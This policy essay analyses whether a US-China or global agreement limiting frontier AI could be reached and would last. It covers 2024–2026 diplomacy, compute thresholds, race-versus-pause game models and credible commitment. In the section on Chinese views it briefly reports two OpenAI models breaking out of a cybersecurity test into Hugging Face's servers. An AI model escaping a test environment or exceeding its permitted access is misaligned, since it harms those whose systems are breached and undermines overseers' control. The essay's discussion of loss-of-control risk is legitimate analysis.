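# Could a Global Agreement on AI Development Be Reached, and Would It Last?

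## What a global AI agreement would contain and where talks stand

A global AI agreement would be a set of promises among governments about how they and the companies under their laws build, test and use the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI. As of early December 2026, no international agreement limits how capable these systems may be. The United States and China, home to nearly all of the leading developers, have agreed to discuss the technology's risks, to warn each other of serious incidents and, according to the United States, to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Further commitments are still only proposals.

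Whether governments could go further involves two questions. The first is feasibility, or whether the necessary states would enter an agreement with given terms. The second is durability, or whether they would still be complying years later, after power, technology and governments have changed. Either can hold without the other. Talks between the US and China, for example, proved feasible but not durable. Officials from the two countries held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. The channel did not survive the subsequent change of US government, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

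### From talks to a ban

Whether a global AI agreement could be reached and would last depends heavily on how much the parties would have to give up. Talks and incident warnings require the least, since no party loses any capability by joining. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes an arrangement of this kind in which the two countries would agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, share information routinely, set procedures for notifying each other, and consult afterwards on what happened. The definitions matter because two governments that disagree about what counts as an incident will also disagree about when one should have notified the other.

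A more demanding option is shared prohibitions, under which both sides renounce particular uses of AI but remain free to build whatever they like. Presidents Biden and Xi came close to one in Lima in late 2024, when, according to Asia Society, they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The industry analyst Paul Triolo has suggested a longer list of red lines, covering AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. An analysis from Brookings, the Washington think tank, concludes that even this is more than anyone can reasonably hope for in the next phase of talks.

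A further step would have governments declare large training runs to each other. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, as distinct from the computation people later spend on using it. Compute is the general word for the chips and for the quantity of calculation done on them. Developers count it in single arithmetic operations, and a common rule of thumb for a training run is

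C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Take a model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, as an illustration. The run needs about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. A chip of the class of Nvidia's H200 manages roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so the run would keep some 26,000 chips busy for 100 days. That takes a large building and a lot of electricity, which is why people who want an agreement keep coming back to compute.

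A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a developer must declare a training run, get a licence for it, or not start it. The European Union already uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to decide which developers have extra safety duties under its AI Act. In an agreement between states, each government would tell the other about training runs above the threshold, perhaps including where they take place and how the finished models did on safety tests. Both governments would keep their models but share information that they and their companies would much rather keep private.

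The most demanding agreements would limit development itself. A cap sets a maximum size for training runs. A pause stops work above some threshold for a fixed period or until developers meet a condition. A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, would have no end date. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to aim for the mild end of this range, with "some constraints" on China's development of AI and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. According to the Brookings analysis, McGuire wrongly treats a dialogue about reducing risk as an arms-control negotiation. Many advocates also want diplomats to negotiate arms control, while the diplomats are discussing how to reduce risk.

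All of this is more tractable because so few firms and countries can build frontier AI. Most firms can't afford to. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, give the example of Stargate, an infrastructure partnership between OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX that Trump announced in January 2025 at a cost of $500 billion, though actual spending has lagged well behind. The number of countries is limited by supply chains, since advanced chips depend on lithography machines, chip designs, packaging methods and trained engineers, and the United States and its allies hold most of these. Estimates that Dodge and Hochberg cite give these bottlenecks a half-life of five to ten years, so an agreement that relied on them might need rebuilding within a decade.

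Developers can also get around the bottlenecks. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 after training that reportedly cost under $6 million, and Dodge and Hochberg think it almost certain that the company trained it using the outputs of Western models. If they're right, a compute threshold would cover the firm that advances the frontier but could miss a firm that copies its work soon afterward with less compute.

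A treaty binds states in international law, and in the United States it normally needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. A political statement needs only the leaders' agreement, so they can make one quickly and their successors can drop it about as fast. Everything the United States and China have agreed on AI so far is a political statement. A deal between the two countries could cover most frontier AI development, but it would leave out places such as Taiwan, which makes the chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines used to produce them, along with anyone who catches up later. A global agreement could include them, but many more governments would be able to delay it.

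### Where the diplomacy stands

The current talks began in Beijing in May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that officials had held the first session during the eighth round of trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

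The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in the 2024 talks with China. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says they focused on national security and technology governance, while Chinese officials seemed to view the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent now does much of the American work, and the 2026 dialogue looks closer to the Chinese approach.

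Some of the people building AI had also started asking for restraint. Researcher Jacob Coxon publicly quit Anthropic, accusing it and other AI companies of gambling with people's lives. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei then called for stricter regulation of frontier development. Amodei argued that this would require cooperation between the United States and China, but also warned that China must not become the dominant AI power. By 14 September, the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) had collected experts' assessments of "new commitments" from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies.

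Neither the US nor the Chinese government liked the idea at first. Trump dismissed fears of existential risk from AI as a "sick conspiracy" to give China the advantage. The Chinese leadership and Chinese-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to give the United States the advantage. At least one side is wrong about who would gain from a slowdown.

The rhetoric had softened by the time Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government then published its own account of what the two leaders had agreed. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews quotes its AI passage alongside the matching one from China's State Council. The Chinese list also appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), where AI is seventh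 of eight items.

| | White House wording | Chinese wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | the two countries "established" it | the two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | to exchange views on risks and benefits | to exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
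| Channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |

The obvious difference between the American and Chinese texts is vocabulary. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Readers of American documents from September 2026 onwards could easily take "SI Dialogue" to mean talks about machines far smarter than people, when the two governments had agreed to discuss AI.

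The two versions nearly match in substance, which is mildly encouraging because it means each government told its own public much the same thing. Matching was easier because the texts contain little. Neither requires anyone to do anything to an AI system, and Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit but cited analysts who thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

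In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the November exchange as upcoming and reported that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

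Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. It was their third meeting of the year. They held hands and hugged briefly but did not resolve their dispute over chips, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The next day, Bessent gave two versions of what the leaders had agreed on military AI, in an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first was that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second was that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. An AI system that chose its own targets within an operation approved by a general would violate the first but comply with the second.

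The Chinese foreign ministry's account doesn't settle which version is right. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the ministry said Xi called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control, but its account described no specific safety mechanism. The same day, Trump told APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. That week, AsiaOne reports, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. So the American position in late 2026 combines bilateral warnings, opposition to global rules and an effort to keep China behind.

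China's stated position is more favourable to global rules. On 28 September, a reporter asked the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether a dialogue with the United States was enough. Guo said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, and that bilateral talks should continue too (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang had also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. The Chinese government presents it as a way for countries to cooperate. Dodge and Hochberg regard it as a rival to the British and American AI safety institutes, in which the Chinese government would set the rules. Both descriptions could be accurate, since governments that found international organisations usually expect some influence over them.

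In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence but does not prescribe policy, and neither body has the power to limit what anyone builds. Governments have also been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 but have not agreed on any binding rules. In December 2024 the General Assembly passed a resolution to supplement the Geneva talks with consultations in New York.

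Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Ng notes that the trade truce between the two countries runs only to 10 January 2027. The AI dialogue grew out of the trade talks, so a collapse of the truce might well end the dialogue too.

### The sceptical argument in six premises

Many people conclude from this record that a serious agreement is out of reach. The fullest recent statement of that view is a July 2026 essay by Michaela Dodge, a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. (A note on the first page discloses that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote most of the middle section, on the state of AI.) Dodge and Hochberg think the Chinese government favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat and because, being behind, it would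 gain from slowing everyone else down. They want the United States to go as fast as possible and to deny chips, software and expertise to China and its partners.

Their case, with one addition, breaks down into six premises. Some concern entry, meaning whether states would sign at all, and some concern duration.

1. Each side gains more by racing than by holding back. Dodge and Hochberg believe that no country can be a great power without its own cutting-edge AI, so states will undermine any framework that really restricts them. They put the likelihood that a treaty would limit such work in autocracies at "essentially zero". This premise is about entry. If it holds, there will be no meaningful agreement for anyone to break.

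2. A one-party state cannot bind itself. American law generally stands behind the treaties that the United States signs, whereas in China, they argue, politics comes before rules and the Communist Party can make sure that its members ignore what it has promised. What China lacks on this view is the capacity for credible commitment: a promise others can believe because breaking it would cost the promiser more than keeping it. The premise concerns duration, though a government that expects the other side's promise to fail has little reason to sign. It's worth remembering that the Geneva channel lapsed after a change of government in Washington, so one-party rule is not the only thing that can make a commitment fragile.

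3. China has broken earlier promises. The evidence in the essay is mostly about trade: China took the access to foreign markets that its agreements offered, and used state power to fend off enforcement at home. This too is about duration, and it is a claim about a record, which can be checked case by case.

4. Cheating on AI could not be seen. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and draft a phishing campaign at noon, with "no inspectable change in inventory". What counts in the competition is chip time, trained models, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg hold that none of these lends itself to inspections or ceilings. If so, verification, meaning the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party is keeping its obligations, fails before it starts. That would stop cautious governments from entering and would leave those that did enter free to cheat.

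5. Nobody could answer cheating or withdrawal in time. Dodge and Hochberg supply half of this. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and lacked the will to do anything about it. The addition is speed. A breakout is a move, secret or open, to gain a decisive advantage by breaking an agreement, and the response window is the time in which the other side can still answer before it has lost its position. If AI advances fast enough, the window could close while governments are still arguing about the evidence. This premise concerns duration.

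6. Past agreements failed in comparable cases. The essay cites Versailles, a poor Soviet and Russian record of compliance with arms-control treaties, and Atoms for Peace, the nuclear-sharing programme that President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, some of whose technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. These examples are evidence about duration. They are also slightly awkward for the claim that rivals always do better by racing, since most of them begin with rivals signing something. For the stronger claim, about entry, the essay relies on the strategist Colin Gray, who held that meaningful limits between such adversaries are politically impossible.

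The six premises are stronger objections to some kinds of agreement than to others. All six apply to a cap on training runs. An incident channel could work even if all six are true, because it doesn't require anyone to stop racing and a party would gain little by staying silent.

Dodge and Hochberg's proposal is also in tension with their claim that inspectors could never keep track of compute. They want the United States and its allies to control the whole supply, including "the chips already in the wild", against China's active resistance. They concede that current controls leak badly. Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over servers allegedly containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. If better enforcement could fix that without China's consent, it's hard to see why counting chips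 with its consent should be impossible.

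## Whether the United States and China would gain from mutual restraint

The first premise is that each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. That depends on how a government ranks four outcomes: both sides pause, both race, only it races, and only the other side races. The premise holds under the ranking that game theorists call the prisoner's dilemma. In the table, 4 is the best outcome and 1 the worst, and the first number in each cell is the United States' ranking.

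| Prisoner's dilemma | China pauses | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China pauses, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by pausing and 2 by racing. So the United States races either way. China reasons the same way, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3 by both pausing. Promising to pause doesn't help, because each government would do better by breaking the promise.

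The trust game, also called the stag hunt, differs only in that 3 and 4 change places.

| Trust game | China pauses | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US pauses | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| US races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If each government would rather pause with the other than race ahead alone, a joint pause is self-enforcing, meaning that each prefers to keep it without a higher authority compelling it. A joint race is also stable, because neither wants to pause alone. Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects of the other, and diplomacy and inspection can change those expectations.

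*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms build-ups in 1978 as both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. Dasdan argues that AI development has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma if certain payoff conditions hold, and rates it as harder to coordinate than climate change or nuclear weapons, on an index that Dasdan calls heuristic. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation if they are patient and can detect and punish defections well enough. Cooperation is harder to sustain if a single defection could win the whole contest.

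### A model of racing and pausing

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to work out which ranking applies. In the model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and four quantities determine the value of each choice.

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far ahead the leader is. It sets the leader's chance of winning when both make the same choice.
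- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where coming second costs nothing, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be relative to how good a safe win would be. (It has nothing to do with the C for compute in the previous section.) It falls on both countries, whoever causes the catastrophe.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, stands for doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence and who is best placed to. In the formulas, a higher σ makes both a lead and the extra speed from racing count for less.

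Racing carries an assumed 15% risk that the winner's system ends in catastrophe. Pausing carries none. A pause in this model is temporary, so someone still wins in the end, but safely. A country's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

where s is its own safety level and r is its rival's. Each is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

Suppose the two countries are level (Δ = 0), the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.2. Each has a 50% chance of winning if they choose alike. If only one races, its chance rises to 68%. Now let a catastrophe be half as bad as a safe win is good, so C = 0.5. Racing against a country that has paused is worth

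0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 0.5) ≈ 0.53

which beats the 0.50 from a joint pause. If the other country races, racing is worth 0.35 and pausing 0.27. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the sceptics' premise holds.

Raising C changes the answer.

| Own choice, rival's choice | C = 0.5 | C = 1.5 | C = 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause, pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race, pause | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
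| Pause, race | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Race, race | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

When C is between about 0.76 and 2.16, the two countries are in a trust game, where each does better by pausing if its rival pauses and by racing if its rival races. At C = 1.5, for example, pausing is the better reply to a pause (0.50 against 0.42), and racing is the better reply to a race (0.20 against 0.17). The trust required falls quickly as C rises within this range. At C = 1, a government should pause only if it thinks the other is at least 70% likely to pause too, while at C = 1.5 about 30% is enough. Above the range, at C = 2.5 for instance, a country does better by pausing even if its rival races.

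Roussel and colleagues call these three outcomes Preemption (both race), Trust (coordination needed) and Safe Harmony (both pause). A fourth, Subversion, appears when one country is ahead: the leader pauses and the laggard races. If Δ is 0.2, the leader has a 73% chance of winning when both race or both pause, and Subversion occurs for any C between 0.70 and 1.57. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and doesn't want to ruin its win, while the laggard races because it has little to lose.

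I would put most weight on the fact that these thresholds exist, because their exact values depend heavily on the inputs.

The 15% is an interpretation of surveys in which the median forecast for human extinction is often around 5%, and in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes roughly that severe. The formulas also assume that a country that takes less risk gains less speed. A sceptic would say that racing is both fast and fairly safe. If racing kept the same speed advantage but carried only a 2% risk, the threshold for joining a mutual pause would rise from 0.76 to about 12, meaning that a disaster would have to be about twelve times as bad as winning is good. Human extinction might well meet that threshold, but a very expensive accident would not.

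The result also depends on the model's other assumptions. Halving σ to 0.1 raises the threshold to 1.59, which puts a government with C = 1.5 back in a prisoner's dilemma. The model has only two players and one round. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding countries would leave less room for a pause, and they concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The model shows that racing need not always be the better choice, but it can't be used to determine which game the United States and China are playing.

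### Whether a lead would be decisive

The worked example assumes that the winner takes everything, which is close to what many advocates of racing believe. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage", perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. He also thinks a lead is good for safety, because a country that is comfortably ahead has room for some caution that it wouldn't have in a close race. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, lists ways the military advantage might arise, including drone swarms and decisive cyber weapons, and presumes that a strong enough AI could upend nuclear deterrence.

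In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers, and argue that racing would itself add to catastrophic risks, including nuclear instability. (Dung is also one of Roussel's co-authors.) Whether the winner could dominate depends largely on how quickly it could turn a better AI system into usable military power. To disarm a nuclear rival, it would have to find and disable nearly all of the rival's submarines and missiles before any could fire. A superintelligence might make that possible, but the rival would have some time to respond.

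The disagreement greatly affects the model's result. If W is 0.7 instead of 1 and everything else stays as in the worked example, the threshold for joining a mutual pause falls from 0.76 to 0.23. A government that worried only moderately about catastrophe could then rationally accept a pause.

The belief that a lead would be decisive can also make racing less attractive. Mowshowitz thinks countries facing a rival's superintelligence might consider preventive action, up to war. Roussel and colleagues' model includes the speed gained by racing and the risk of losing control, but not the risk of being attacked. Adding that risk would lower the value of racing for both countries, and the reduction would be larger the more decisive they believed a lead to be.

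Some of the people promoting the AI race also profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement by Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Such advocacy is a reason not to treat Washington's belief in a winner-takes-all race as independent evidence that the race is winner-takes-all, though Wang could still be right.

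### What the Chinese government believes

The model gives both players the same value of C, but each government acts on its own estimate, and mutual restraint requires both estimates to be high enough. If the United States puts C at 1.5 and China puts it at 0.5, China will race regardless, and the United States will do better by racing too.

The strongest recent sign of Chinese concern appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal. The article warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, but it didn't call for slowing down. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) collects reactions to the article. The China specialist Matt Sheehan considers it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Other readers may take it as the journal's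 own view and not a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also read 智能爆发, the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion", more loosely as "intelligence burst".

In July, after two OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, *Qiushi*'s website published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (roughly, "Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"). In it, Zhong (2026) wrote that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk. Zhong repeated the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of it, a range that happens to include the 15% in the model. But Zhong proposed governing AI faster while continuing to develop it, and blamed the incident on America's market-first approach. Someone who accepts the risk but thinks the other country is causing it could support restraint for that country alone.

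China's security services seem to have different priorities. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a September essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, whose top concern was the threat to social stability from deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare", followed by cyberattacks. The essay doesn't mention human extinction. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, likewise sees China's pursuit of AI as inseparable from preserving the Party's control. A government with these fears has good reason to restrict how people use AI, but less reason to limit the models' capabilities unless it also expects to lose control of them.

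Chinese officials and state media keep promoting AI. In a May article in *Qiushi*, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, Yu (2026), the president of a government research academy, presented faster AI development as a strategic question for the country. Ten days after the November warning, People's Daily's *The intelligent economy* (2026) described AI as a new engine of growth. Others in China are more cautious. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences under the subtitle "Better slow than sorry", though Zeng is a researcher and doesn't speak for the government. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, reports that Chinese and American experts have continued to discuss loss of control in unofficial talks.

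Chinese companies' stated aims are hard to reconcile with an early pause. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. According to jacquesthibs, the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". The same post suggests that Chinese firms take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If that's right, they may be pursuing self-improvement without expecting it to lead to what *Qiushi* warned about.

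### What the US administration believes

Trump's statements support both racing and restraint, though more of them favour racing. *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) reports that during a visit to Ireland in mid-September, the president said that "whoever wins AI wins" and that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", but also that "we can put guardrails". On 26 September, just after the summit with Xi, Trump ruled out "putting on brakes" and likened fears about AI to hoaxes (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). By 20 November he was saying that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". In the model's terms, this sounds like a government that puts W near 1 and the risk of catastrophe near zero, though its view of the risk seems to have shifted somewhat recently.

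Roussel and colleagues argue that concern about AI is rising worldwide. They cite Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration that year, and polling in which 64% of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, and public opinion has not settled American policy.

So neither government has publicly endorsed a value of C high enough to make a pause its best choice. Both made statements in November 2026 that would have been surprising in September, but neither has yet had to give anything up for making them.

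### Whether being ahead or behind decides it

Dodge and Hochberg say China is interested in arms control because it is behind. But a limit that froze both countries where they stood would lock in the American lead. China would gain from a cap that only the United States had already reached, or from a limit that only the United States obeyed. In the model, the laggard has less reason to stop than the leader. With Δ at 0.2, the leader would join a mutual pause at any value of C, while the laggard would join only if C were above 1.57.

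China's conduct also doesn't fit well with the explanation that a government wants limits because it is losing. According to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), the Chinese government saw September's calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back, which would be a strange response if it wanted limits for that reason. It does ask for a larger role for the UN and, in Zhong's article, an end to stretching "national security" to cover AI. Both would suit a country that is behind, but neither would limit anyone's models. Chinese writers also don't all accept that the country is far behind. *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) places it in the first tier of global AI development. And the Party's fear of losing control at home would remain even if China took the lead.

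Being ahead is not enough to justify racing. Trump suggested otherwise in September when he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." That is a reasonable objection to pooling research, but two countries can pause without showing each other how their models work. The leader has more reason to worry about pausing alone, which in the model, with Δ at 0.2, raises the laggard's chance of winning from 27% to 44%. Even so, if C is 1.5, the leader gets a payoff of 0.46 by pausing alone, compared with 0.40 from a joint race. To justify racing, the leader must also believe that a catastrophe is unlikely or would not do much harm, as Trump appeared to believe in September.

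At the same values, the laggard gains almost nothing by racing while the leader pauses. Its payoff is 0.274 if it races and 0.269 if it doesn't. Lowering W from 1 to 0.97, for instance through a promise to share some of the benefits of superintelligence, would make the laggard pause. These figures are too precise to take literally, but they suggest that the leader could sometimes secure restraint with a fairly small concession, provided the laggard believed the leader would keep its promise.

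## Whether a one-party state can bind itself and its own companies

A country that holds back in return for a concession has to trust the other side to deliver it. The sceptics' second premise is that nobody can trust China to do so. Dodge and Hochberg worry that the leadership could sign an agreement and then make sure that Party members ignore it. Specialists in Chinese politics often worry instead that the leadership might sincerely order everyone to comply, but regulators, provinces and companies wouldn't.

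These two worries are in tension, because a Party strong enough to make its members ignore a treaty should also be able to make many of them obey one. But an order to ignore a limit on AI would be easier to enforce than an order to obey it, since most of the officials and companies involved would profit from ignoring the limit.

### What makes a promise believable

A government tempted to cheat still has reason to keep its promise if, roughly,

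G < p × (H + F)

where G is the gain from cheating, p is the chance of discovery, H is the cost at home and F is the cost abroad, such as sanctions or a rival restarting its own programme. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that G, H and F are all 3 and p is 0.6. Cheating then has an expected cost of 3.6, so the government keeps its promise. If H is only 1, the expected cost falls to 2.4 and the government cheats. If inspectors then raise p to 0.8, the cost is 3.2 and it complies again. So even if China's leaders would pay little at home for breaking a promise, they could still make a credible one, but inspectors and foreign governments would have to do more of the work.

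Political scientists call H an audience cost. The idea goes back to Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), which models a crisis in which two leaders choose at each moment whether to attack, escalate or back down. Backing down hurts a leader more at home the longer the public confrontation has lasted. In the model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, and relative military strength has no direct effect once the crisis has begun. Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states.

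That theory is about threats, and applying it to treaties takes a further step. Even for threats, there are hardly any clear cases of audience costs mattering in the crises since 1945. Leaders tend to avoid threats they couldn't back out of, and the public seems to care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches what the leader said earlier.

Voters can also want their government to break a promise. Democracies violate investment treaties about as often as other governments do, plausibly because elected leaders side with their own voters over foreign investors. If Americans came to think that China was pulling ahead in AI, a president might lose more support at home by keeping a limit than by abandoning it, which would make H negative.

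### Who could punish a Chinese leader

An autocrat can also face an audience, such as a politburo or a group of generals, if it can remove the leader, cares about broken commitments, and is visible enough that foreigners know the leader is at risk. Nikita Khrushchev faced such an audience. His colleagues removed him in 1964 after securing the cooperation of the KGB, which he didn't control well enough to learn of the plot. Such insiders may be better placed than voters to punish cheating on an AI agreement, since they would probably know about a secret programme long before any newspaper did.

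Some statistical evidence supports this. A country that believes a threat should be less likely to respond with military action. In military disputes between 1946 and 1999, after allowing for factors such as relative power and distance, the estimated chance of a military response was about 27% whether the threat came from a democracy or a single-party state. It was 48% when the threat came from a personalist regime, in which one ruler controls the security services and hands out the top jobs. Democracies look more credible than autocracies on average mainly because the autocratic average includes personalist regimes.

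So it matters a great deal whether China is still a single-party regime in this sense or has become a personalist one. Shirk argues in *China in Xi's "New Era"* that Xi is returning the country to personalistic dictatorship after decades of collective leadership. Wen lists the evidence in *The Personalist Republic of China*. Xi's anti-corruption campaign has prosecuted hundreds of senior officials, including possible rivals. Xi reorganised the armed forces to answer more directly to him, and in 2023 he abruptly dismissed the commanders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles. The Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body, consists of loyalists. Wen's article is an opinion piece, but this evidence is largely on the public record, and it closely matches the definition of personalist rule as control of the security services and appointments.

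Good Authority's *Did Xi Jinping Just Become China's Strongman?* answered "not quite", but it was published before the Rocket Force purge and before Xi installed a longtime loyalist as premier. The argument that autocrats also face audiences is therefore a good answer to the claim that no one-party state can commit itself, but it is weaker when applied to China in 2026.

The concentration of power also makes China's promises depend on Xi Jinping, who is 73. Jamestown Foundation's *Terminal Authority* describes an emerging succession crisis after the removal of presidential term limits. Xi's successor might keep an AI agreement, but foreign governments have little evidence for judging how likely that is, whereas they can read what American presidential candidates say about a treaty before an election.

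### What the statistics cover

Most of the research on whether democracies keep their promises concerns military alliances, because there are many of them and their end dates are known. Gaubatz (1996), in *Democratic states and commitment in international relations*, found that alliances between democracies last longer than others. Alliances between a democracy and a non-democracy didn't share this advantage, so the finding gives no reason to expect an agreement between the United States and China to last longer. Leeds (1999), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, used a database of events between countries and found that a democracy and an autocracy cooperate less readily than two democracies or two autocracies do. This result is more discouraging, because it suggests that the difficulty comes from pairing different kinds of government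 and not only from China being an autocracy.

The American system does well at keeping alliances through changes of leadership, when it might be expected to do worst. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) examined bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001. When a leader with a different base of support took over a non-democracy, the country became more likely to leave an alliance early, but such a change had no effect in democracies. *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) found that democracies were similarly steady in their UN votes and use of sanctions, but that new leaders changed trade policy in both kinds of state. Trade may be the closer comparison for AI, because the current AI dialogue grew out of trade talks and the main American policy on Chinese AI is a set of export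 controls.

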